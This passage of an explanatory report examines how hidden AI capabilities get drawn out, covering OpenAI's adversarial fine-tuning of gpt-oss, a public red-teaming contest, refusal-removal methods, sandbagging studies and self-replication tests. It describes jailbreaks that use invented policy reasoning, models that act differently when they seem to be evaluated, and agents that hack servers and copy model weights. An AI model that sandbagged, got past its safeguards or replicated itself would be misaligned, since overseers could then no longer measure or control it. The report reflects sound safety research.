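| Mistakes in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Below 54% |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Below 36.4% |
| Four outside biology tests | About equal on average | No overall figure |
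| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Three points lower | Not measured |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Equal, at 0% | Not measured |

Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. On the long questions, the released model scored about zero because it wouldn't answer, while the fine-tuned one did better than the experts. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and the special training made almost no difference there. It didn't try the browser in 74% of those attempts, and it often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon.

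The researchers tried several other ways of improving the hacking scores, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps. None added more than four percentage points. This could mean that gpt-oss-120b had little hacking ability left to draw out, or that the team didn't find the right method. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their harnesses were simple. Other researchers had got better results from harnesses that divide the work among several agents.

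Simply trying more often helped more. The hacking score counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate what would happen with k attempts, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α is 1, this is the search formula used earlier for crowds. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They think that many attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system, but could be feasible for someone searching open source code for flaws. A crowd could easily supply them, and so could one patient person with a computer that runs all night.

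OpenAI concluded that even its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. The paper's abstract also describes the fine-tuned model as weaker than o3. It was weaker on most of OpenAI's own tests, but the two models were about equal on the four outside tests, which OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. By then, o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model in biology, because in July 2025 the company had treated another closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High.

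The decision to release gpt-oss also rested on a comparison with other open-weight models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was generally the most capable of them in biology, but on most tests at least one existing model came close. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Two of the three comparison models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI could therefore argue that its release would add little to a danger that other companies had just increased. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this kind of argument, which is that a series of releases could each add very little danger and still end at a dangerous level.

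### What the outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. As a result, it added more training on protocol mistakes, a new biology test with questions that aren't online, and a clearer account of how often the model refused.

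METR (2025) mainly objected that nobody outside OpenAI could tell what score would have counted as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" and had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not share those thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

The verdict on o3, and so on gpt-oss, depended heavily on a single test. METR notes that o3 had outscored the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a signal the other tests didn't. The new test of unpublished protocols gives some support to OpenAI's conclusion, since o3 also scored below the experts there.

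In its review, METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI did not ask METR what might happen if a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, retrained gpt-oss for ordinary purposes and published the new weights. This question is especially relevant to crowds because a hobbyist could then start from those weights, with a particularly large step of the work already done.

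Nobody outside OpenAI repeated the experiment. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations apart from the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. If that is right, amateurs in 2025 couldn't have matched OpenAI's fine-tuning either. Without a replication, people outside OpenAI have to take its word for how well it did the fine-tuning.

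On the training clock, OpenAI clearly came first in biology and hacking, since it had measured both before anyone else could download the weights.

### The public contest

The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it was open to researchers, developers and hobbyists, and that gpt-oss-20b could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory. Over 5,900 people took part and submitted more than 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research centre MCML. That is roughly one entry for every ten participants, though some entries came from teams. MCML published the announcement on 27 August, so the contest probably lasted about three weeks.

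Weedon (2025) explains in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that entrants had to find new vulnerabilities. This rule discouraged people from submitting minor variations on old jailbreaks, which had been a problem in earlier contests. But the contest asked for flaws and harmful behaviour, so someone who showed that the model was unexpectedly good at something dangerous might not have thought it was meant for them.

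Four of the successful entries give an idea of what people found.

- Charles Ye and a partner got past the model's refusals by adding invented reasoning to their prompts. In one example, the false reasoning claimed that company policy let users with a lucky coin receive restricted information.
- Shuo Chen and colleagues, whom MCML's announcement places in the top 20, also worked on ways past refusals. They looked for general weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about its rules.
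- Nils Durner received an honourable mention for work on several problems. These included ways past refusals, leaks of private material that the model had been given, and what the judges called "evaluation-aware sandbagging".
- Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, was one of ten winners of $50,000. Its entry, with University College London, tested the model as an agent.

Two of the four entries were mainly about refusals, Durner's covered refusals and behaviour under test, and Holistic AI's was about agents. None was mainly about a dangerous capability that OpenAI had missed. At least two of the teams included professional researchers, from a company and from universities. Four entries are too few to show how all the prizes were divided, but they fit the pattern in bug bounties, which also attract skilled outsiders.

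Ye's entry shows how having the weights can help the public study a model's flaws. Durner explains in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the team trained a classifier on the model's internal activity and found that gpt-oss-20b represented the invented reasoning much as it represented its own. This helps explain why the trick worked, and someone using a closed model through a website couldn't have done this analysis. The trick also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, so searching an open model exposed a flaw in one that the public couldn't inspect.

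A small team at the University of Chicago had come close to finding the same weakness. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues spent about 15 hours trying to jailbreak gpt-oss-20b and judged it exceptionally resistant to prompt-only attacks. They also noticed that it often referred to its "policy" when it refused and sometimes invented a new policy when it complied. Ye's prompts supplied an invented policy from the start.

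Durner's work on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, has the most bearing on capability, because a laboratory could underestimate a model that sandbags. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Durner describes the finding as an inconsistency in how the model behaves when it seems to be under evaluation. This inconsistency does not by itself reveal hidden skill, and nothing in Durner's account suggests that OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss were too low.

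The contest was a weak test of whether crowds find dangerous capabilities. It used a model with about a sixth as many parameters as the one OpenAI had fine-tuned, so there was less to find. Few entrants could have afforded extensive training, and none would have had much reason to try it when a clever prompt could win the same $50,000.

### Has anyone beaten OpenAI's estimate?

The contest ended long ago, but people have kept using gpt-oss. A brief search of research preprints found no one who had made either model perform more dangerously than OpenAI estimated. The only relevant documents it found were OpenAI's own paper and model card, though a more thorough search might find other sources.

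How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would have been to report such a result. Let g be the chance, before looking at the public record, that OpenAI seriously underestimated the model. Let s be the chance that, if it did, somebody would by now have surfaced the fact where a quick search could find it. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that OpenAI underestimated the model is

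g(1 − s) / (1 − gs).

Suppose g is 20%. Silence then reduces the chance to about 2% if s is 90%, but only to about 15% if s is 30%. These numbers are invented, but the lower value of s seems closer to the truth, particularly for biology. Several of the biology tests are private and OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so an outsider who got a better result would struggle to prove it. A responsible person might also choose not to publish a more dangerous version of the model, and a malicious one would have good reason to keep it secret.

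The lack of public findings is more informative for hacking. OpenAI took its hacking puzzles from public competitions, and anyone can show that a model has solved one. People also gain a reputation by publishing good hacking tools. But gpt-oss has had much stronger open-weight competitors since 2025, and people who enjoy building such tools have probably moved on to them.

o3 is also now a dated point of comparison. SecureBio has since run the four biology tests on an unreleased version of a later model, which scored higher on virology troubleshooting than any other model SecureBio had tested. Training gpt-oss-120b to score slightly above o3 would now show that OpenAI's estimate was too low, but it would add little to the danger from newer models, so few people have a reason to spend a large training budget on it.

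### How much can a small team draw out?

OpenAI's test relied on a single team to anticipate what the public would do with the model. Whether one team can realistically do that depends partly on why a model fails to show a dangerous ability. The model may refuse to use material it has learned, may never have learned it, or may hide a skill it has.

Small teams can remove a model's refusals very effectively. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for removing a model's safeguards and comparing the model before and after. The four researchers work at FAR.AI, which later helped to test Thinking Machines' models. They studied two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In one method, they fine-tuned each model on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In another, which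 required no training, they removed the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing.

They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two numbers:

accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model gets right on a test of weapons-related knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is the difference between accuracy multiplied by compliance before and after the safeguards are removed.

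Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology, but without safeguards they complied with up to 95%. Their accuracy hardly changed, staying at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both, compliance multiplied by accuracy would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from about 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The increase is greater for larger models because they know more, but with safeguards on, a large model looks about as harmless as a small one.

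This is good evidence that testing only the released version is misleading, and that one person working alone can remove most refusals. It is weaker evidence about danger, because the questions have four possible answers, and a model that guessed at random and complied with 95% of requests would score about 0.24. Answering a harmless question correctly is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality scores of the Llama models' answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the method without training avoided most of that loss.

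The researchers also found little public evidence that leading developers of open models were running such tests. Meta generally did not publish figures for dangerous capabilities, Alibaba reported only a brief safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported none. OpenAI's experiment was therefore unusually thorough for its time.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that attackers have less knowledge to draw out. OpenAI did this to some extent with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biology and roughly halving some other biology data. The reduction seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by adding such data back, but they didn't try it, and they say further training on the filtered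 material could have raised their scores.

Filtering went further in Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers left a large class of viruses out of its training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how a small team undid much of this with brief, very cheap fine-tuning. The team measured how well the model predicted the missing sequences, which is far from making a working virus. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as a way to slow attackers without stopping them, and adds that undoing it has historically taken time and skill. AI agents that write and run code could reduce the time and skill needed, for amateurs as well as experts.

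Deliberately hidden skills are harder to study because nobody knows which skills an ordinary model may be hiding. Researchers therefore train a model to hide a skill and see whether testers can recover it, as in *The Elicitation Game*. Often the model is "password-locked", meaning that it performs badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. Because the researchers know what the model can do, they can measure how much of the skill the testers recover.

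In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers tested ten models, some of which had been built to underperform. Further training drew out hidden abilities, but the researchers caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. With only ten models and one team of testers, they could not estimate how often such methods would work. They found some of the other promising techniques only after the game, when the testers already knew the answers.

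*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) takes this criticism further. The researchers found that prompting or further training could easily recover the hidden skills in earlier models of this kind, so success on such a model may show only that the skill was badly hidden. They therefore trained new models in stages, first to resist prompting and then to resist further training. These models should provide a better test, though they are still artificial.

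Testers in these experiments usually know which ability they are trying to recover, so they can choose suitable questions and training data. OpenAI's team had the same advantage with biology and hacking, but people searching a new model don't have it. Neither kind of experiment shows how well a small team would do with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test.

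## Capabilities that users found before laboratories did

Users have several times found skills in language models that the developers had not reported. The best-documented cases are harmless, such as arithmetic, reading long texts and playing chess. People had no reason to keep these finds secret, and others could check them in minutes, so the record has dates that can be compared with those of the laboratories' own papers. It also contains the best evidence that a crowd of users can find a capability before a laboratory does.

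### Getting GPT-3 to work in steps

OpenAI opened GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to selected customers in June 2020. Many other people used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used it to write the story. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic when it had to answer at once, but some players noticed that it did better when a character in the story talked through the problem first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern lists early examples in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, including posts from 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid and anonymous threads on the forum 4chan in which players had characters from games and novels reason aloud.

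The trick works because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Writing out the steps allows more computation and lets the model use earlier results in later steps.

In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), another user, Robertson, took the idea further by having GPT-3 add up a list of numbers using a method it had helped to suggest. One copy of the model picked out the first number and another kept the running total. Robertson was fairly confident that any patient person could reproduce this in an hour. But a reader commented that pasting in the same opening question had produced a muddled answer, and that they had also failed to reproduce other people's impressive results. The writer of another comment had "almost quit several times" while looking for the right prompts.

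The laboratories' papers came much later. Researchers at Google published one on "scratchpads" for intermediate results in late 2021, and in January 2022, 18 months after kleptid's posts, they published the paper that made "chain of thought" the usual name for the technique. Putting worked examples with intermediate steps in the prompt raised the score of Google's PaLM model on a set of school maths problems from 17.9% to 58.1%. Later in 2022, another team found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's score on a set of word problems from 18% to 79%. *Techniques to improve reliability*, a guide OpenAI published for its customers in September 2022, gives "it depends" as the answer to what to do when GPT-3 fails a task, with options that include searching for a better prompt and assuming that the model can't do it.

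The time it takes to write a paper can't explain an eighteen-month gap, so the players do seem to have found this capability first. The general idea was older, since researchers at DeepMind had trained a model in 2017 to write out its reasoning on algebra problems. The players discovered that GPT-3 could do it without any further training. The case also shows the blind spots in the search model, because a professional tester in 2020 would probably not have thought of giving arithmetic problems to a fictional wolf goddess.

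### Longer texts for LLaMA

Meta's LLaMA models, whose weights spread online in March 2023, had a context window of only 2,048 tokens, meaning they could handle roughly 1,500 words at a time. Hobbyists wanted longer conversations and stories, and one who used the name kaiokendev found a way to extend the window.

A model needs to know the order of the tokens it reads. LLaMA gets this from a method that rotates parts of each token's internal representation by angles that depend on its position in the text. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on how far apart they are. LLaMA had never seen a position above 2,048 in training, and its comparisons could go badly wrong beyond that point. The solution was to squeeze a longer text into the range that the model already knew. If L is the old limit and L′ the new one, the token at position m gets the position

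m × L / L′.

Dividing every position by four extends the window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. The 6,000th token then has position 1,500, and the next one has position 1,500.25. The model was not trained on fractional positions, but it handles them much better than positions larger than those in its training. A little fine-tuning then adapts it to the closer spacing.

kaiokendev described this in a blog post in June 2023. Meta's researchers published the same method later that month. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, acknowledge the blog post and say that they learned of it just before their own release. They also measured how well the method worked. The usual score here is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The smallest LLaMA model scored 7.20 on books at its normal limit and over 1,000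 at twice that length. After the change and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it scored 6.95 at 8,192 tokens. Without the change, more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning had only stretched the usable window from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

Meta's team used up to 128 high-end chips to extend models of up to 65 billion parameters, and some of those models reached 32,768 tokens, compared with the 8,192 that kaiokendev had reached. Other hobbyists soon found that fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters also seemed to work. Another pseudonymous user then posted a variation that needed no fine-tuning. *Giraffe* (2023), a comparison from that August, found that the basic method extended the context window better than the others it tested.

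EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, credits both kaiokendev and Chen and colleagues with the discovery. Kaiokendev, a hobbyist, made it public shortly before Chen and colleagues did. But they had trained four sizes of model with several window lengths by the time they published, so they may well have had the idea before kaiokendev's blog post appeared. A tie seems the fairest description, and that is still impressive for one person with no laboratory. Amateurs needed the weights to make this discovery, because someone who uses a model through a website can't change how it numbers its tokens.

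### Chess in a GPT-3.5 model

By 2023 many people had tried to play chess against ChatGPT, which soon made illegal moves. In September OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closed model that continued a text instead of holding a conversation. On 18 September the programmer Grant Slatton reported on Twitter that it could play at a rating of about 1,800, the level of a good club player. It played this well when given a game in standard chess notation and left to write the next move.

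Slatton had earlier reported that GPT models could not play chess, and now attributed that failure to the chat versions. Later that month Mathieu Acher, a French computer scientist, had the model play hundreds of games against chess programs and estimated its rating at about 1,750, although it made an illegal move in 16% of games. The chat models he tried were much less reliable. Training a model to be a chatbot can apparently hide or damage a skill.

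OpenAI may have been fairly sure that its models could play chess. In December 2023 its researchers disclosed, in an appendix to a paper on a different subject, that GPT-4's training data had included chess games, but only those between players rated 1,800 or higher. Somebody at the company must have chosen that threshold. The disclosure concerns GPT-4, not the model that Slatton tested, and OpenAI does not seem to have published measurements of either model's chess ability before users did.

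| Skill | First known public demonstration | Laboratory paper | Did it need open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in steps | AI Dungeon players, July 2020 | Google, late 2021 and January 2022 | No |
| Longer context | kaiokendev, June 2023 | Meta, later in June 2023 | Yes |
| Chess | Slatton, September 2023 | OpenAI mentioned chess data in December 2023 | No |

Users made two of the three discoveries with closed models, so finding a capability requires access to a model but not always its weights. Open weights would have made the chess discovery easier, though, because developers of open models often also publish the version from before chat training, which anyone can test directly.

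All three discoveries fit the conditions under which the search model favours a crowd. The first and third needed one good idea about how to write a prompt, and the second needed a very small change to the AI model's code. Each person could see within minutes whether the idea worked, and others could copy it.

### How much can later work add?

A late discovery is worrying only if it makes the model much more capable. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put the improvements that people make to finished models on a single scale. They called it the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers used an amount of computing C to train a model, and someone then improves it, for example by giving it a calculator. Let C′ be the amount of computing it would take to train a model that scored as well without the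 calculator. The gain is

C′ / C.

Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing to train, so the tools improved results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

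Most of the improvements studied had gains above 5. Working in steps had a gain above 9 on many tests and required no additional training, though it made the model about ten times more expensive to run. Some of the others needed fine-tuning, which typically cost under 1% of the original training. Computing for GPT-4's training cost an estimated $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a small company.

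These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the same method can produce a large gain on one test and none on another. OpenAI's method for teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. A follow-up analysis, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, found serious problems with the measure and too little data for good forecasts. It recommended testing improvements directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

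The survey is good evidence that people will later get much more out of a model than it can do at release, but weaker evidence that amateurs find those abilities first. Professional researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Google or Meta, developed most of the techniques it covers. Having a model work in steps is the only one that hobbyists clearly demonstrated first.

In a 2024 experiment, METR measured how much modest extra effort would add to the work a developer had already done on a model. It gave several versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 tasks, such as building a web server, fixing a broken one or answering a hard question with the help of the web. With the same simple harness, the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%.

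METR's staff then tried to raise the score by adding tools for browsing and editing files, rewriting the prompts, and having the model propose eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, picked the best one. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI's own training had raised it by about three times as much.

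On this evidence, whoever does the first competent round of training, normally the developer, gets most of the easy gains. METR also tested two popular open source harnesses of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness, even though thousands of enthusiasts had been using AutoGPT. The comparison is slightly unfair to both, because METR had to adapt them to its own system.

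METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Its researchers could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed one kind of training, and they thought full access to the weights might give much better results. People who download an open-weight model have that access. Most of the tasks were also ordinary and similar to those OpenAI had probably trained for, so further work might improve performance more on dangerous tasks.

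### Better harnesses since 2025

Harnesses have improved a great deal since AutoGPT, and some of the most striking results involve open-weight models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, describes a method called recursive self-aggregation, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and repeatedly combines them into better ones. With this method, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, did about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

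Letting a model use more reasoning tokens can have a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The lag between open and closed models can therefore shrink for someone willing to pay more for each answer, which an evaluation with a fixed budget will miss.

Goemans and colleagues think that basic tools and prompting tricks add less as models improve, because a good model does nearly as well without them. Complicated systems may add more, since only a good model can make use of them. Their main example is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a model a code browser and a debugger, and was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. AISLE found flaws in curl after two leading laboratories' tools had nothing left to report, which also suggests that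 complicated systems can add more.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that a model's performance depends strongly on finding the best harness, and that the developer may not find it before release. They cite Poetiq, a start-up that builds systems around other companies' models. They also argue that building such a system is cheap compared with training a model, and that anyone can copy it once the method is public. If so, one skilled person can improve the results of everyone who has the weights.

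But Google built Big Sleep, AISLE is a firm of specialists, and academic researchers developed the method used on Qwen3. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built the most alarming harness that Goemans and colleagues mention, a hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Most of these groups didn't train the model they used, but none of them are hobbyists. As in the bug bounties, the people who get the most out of a model tend to be professionals outside the laboratory that trained it.

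### Has reinforcement learning closed the gap?

Some researchers think that outsiders have much less to find now than in 2020. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning on a very large scale to train models to reason, write code and use tools. Models now work step by step by default, which AI Dungeon players had to prompt GPT-3 to do. If a laboratory has spent millions of dollars on getting the best performance out of a model, a clever prompt should not add much.

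METR's experiment supports this view, since OpenAI's training improved performance far more than METR's additions did. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss-120b better at hacking also supports it, since the attempt achieved very little. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Opus 4 reportedly solved 67% of the problems with only a command line and 74% with a fuller harness. That seven-point gain is useful, but waiting a few months for the next model would probably bring a larger one.

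Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had a very large number of attempts. This suggests that the training was mostly elicitation, making the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. That fits the idea that developers have already drawn out much of the models' latent capability. It also means that the training made some solutions harder to reach, and that someone with the original weights could still find them.

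The best objection is that reinforcement learning works where a computer can check the answer, as it can in maths and code but not in running a business or planning laboratory work. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in 2025, it made many mistakes, which Anthropic thought were very likely due to a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. Abilities of this kind may still have a large elicitation gap. But answers that are hard for a developer to check in training are also hard for a hobbyist to check at home, so the gap may be largest in areas such as biology, where a crowd would do worst.

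The history of the technique raises another objection. Reasoning models showed that earlier models had a good deal of ability that both laboratories and users had largely missed for years, and nobody can rule out another surprise of the same size. The further training that produced GLM-5.3 showed that GLM-5.2 certainly still had undiscovered ability in June 2026, although Z.ai, rather than the public, closed that gap.

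Open-weight models would allow a cleaner test because their weights don't change. Someone could run a year-old model with today's best harness and prompts, and compare its score with the one from its release. If old models' scores kept rising quickly, the gap would still be large. Until there are many such measurements, it seems most likely that the gap has shrunk for coding and maths problems with clear answers, and nobody knows whether it has for other tasks.

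### Failures that nobody remembers

User claims about GPT-3's arithmetic, LLaMA's context and GPT-3.5's chess are famous because they turned out to be true. Users have also made a huge number of claims about secret prompts and hidden abilities that did not hold up, and nobody keeps a list of them. One reader of Robertson's post expected people to share the examples that made GPT-3 look most impressive, especially those where it was hardest to tell how much the human's prompt had contributed.

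This matters because someone has to tell the true claims from the false ones when they first appear. Suppose one claim in 50 is right and each takes two hours to check. By the formula used earlier for bug reports, finding each true one then takes 100 hours of checking. A laboratory that read 4chan in July 2020 would have found a real advance in AI there, but only by picking it out from a great deal of nonsense. The players were first on the release clock, but the delay on the response clock may have been much longer.

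False negatives are just as easy to forget. Slatton had earlier reported in good faith that GPT models couldn't play chess, and many people had seen the same thing. If the instruct model had never come out, that consensus might have lasted for years. A crowd may likewise miss a dangerous capability because everyone is testing the same version of the model in the same way.

The record is also incomplete on the laboratories' side. A hobbyist can post a discovery the same evening, while a company's researchers may spend months on experiments and internal review before they publish. Comparing publication dates therefore favors the hobbyist. With six months allowed for this delay, the AI Dungeon players would still be about a year ahead of Google, but Meta would be well ahead of kaiokendev.

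Some laboratory findings never become papers. OpenAI had no obvious reason to announce that a model could play chess, and a company may keep quiet about a useful technique so that competitors can't copy it. A company has a further reason to keep quiet about a dangerous capability, because describing it might help someone use it.

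## Autonomous replication in expert tests

Experts have tested models for autonomous replication since 2023. Despite the risk of misuse, they have published enough figures to show which parts of replication the models can do and how long a model had been public before anyone tested it for this ability.

### Five linked steps

A model has to complete about five steps to spread without human help. It has to get money or computing power, then gain access to a machine by renting it or breaking into it. Next it has to copy its weights there (about 119 gigabytes for one of the models below) and start the copy, which means installing the right software on unfamiliar hardware. Finally, the copy has to keep running when someone tries to remove it.

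If the steps are independent and have chances of success p₁ to p₅, the chance of completing all five in one try is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

An agent with an 80% chance of success at each of five steps has a 33% chance of completing all five, and this falls to 3% if the chance at each step is 50%. An agent that detects a failed step and repeats it will do better.

The steps also require different skills, including prompting, breaking into servers and installing language models, and someone who has one may lack the others. The model needs a harness that keeps it on task for hours, and the experiment needs an isolated network, because trying it on other people's machines is a crime. As in the search model, every extra step puts amateurs who work alone at a greater disadvantage to experts. Starting the copy may be an exception, since people who run open-weight models at home often set them up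 on unusual hardware.

Researchers can do any of these steps for the model in advance. Much of the disagreement over the results is about which steps they left to the model.

### The first tests, and Fudan's "red line"

METR ran the first well-known tests of autonomous replication in 2023, when it was still part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues defined the capability as acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges. They built four simple agents from closed models, and the agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks. The researchers warned that once a system has this capability, limiting what else it can do may become much harder.

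In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes agents built on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The Llama agent produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%.

However, the setting was easy. The agents already had access to where the copy would run, so they only had to copy the files and start the new model. The LessWrong critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* accepts that the Fudan team "succeeded where OpenAI failed" in getting agents to copy themselves to other file systems, but points out that this did not meet METR's threshold.

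Fudan's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. According to *Self replication AI already can do it*, a post about the study, a copy had to keep working if someone turned the original off. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested o3-mini and Gemini on replication tasks and judged the risk minimal, and the Fudan team says it followed the same protocol. Yet Qwen2.5-32B, probably a weaker model than o3-mini, succeeded in 70% of attempts. The most likely explanation is that the Fudan team used a better harness, an easier version of the task, or both.

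### RepliBench tests the steps separately

In April 2025, the UK's AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark by Black, Stickland and colleagues that covers more of the steps in replication but tests them one at a time. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover getting resources, taking weights out of a secured system, starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

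The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. That sounds more impressive than it is, because

1 − (1 − p)^10

reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%. An agent with that chance at each of five steps would complete the whole chain about once in 740,000 tries, though it would do far better if it could repeat failed steps.

The seven models in AISI's summary of the benchmark were good at getting computing power, for example by navigating cloud providers' websites, but struggled to start copies and keep access to the machines. AISI cautions that a model could pass every separate task and still be unable to combine them.

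In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the Fudan and AISI results point in opposite directions. The results conflict less than this suggests, because the Fudan team found that models could do two of the easier steps in a row, while AISI found that they could not reliably do some of the harder ones. The review came out in October 2026 but covers only systems from before mid-2025, so it leaves out all the experiments described below.

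### Palisade puts hacking and copying together

Palisade Research, a small non-profit, tested hacking and self-replication together in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and install a model and its harness there. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered questions. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage on the first target.

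| Model | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Got the copy running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also succeeded 33% of the time. The closed models cannot access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Qwen3.5-122B's own success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then 6% when its copies had to attack more servers with different weaknesses.

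All these rates leave out runs in which the model refused, which makes sense in a test of capability. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs on the first target, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs.

Most of these models had more trouble with another step than with breaking in. Opus 4.5 took control of the server every time but rarely got a copy running. Most of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed when one agent had to hand the job over to another. A better harness might fix that. Air and colleagues did not tune their harnesses for particular open models or fine-tune any model for replication, so the rates they report are probably well below what a determined team could reach.

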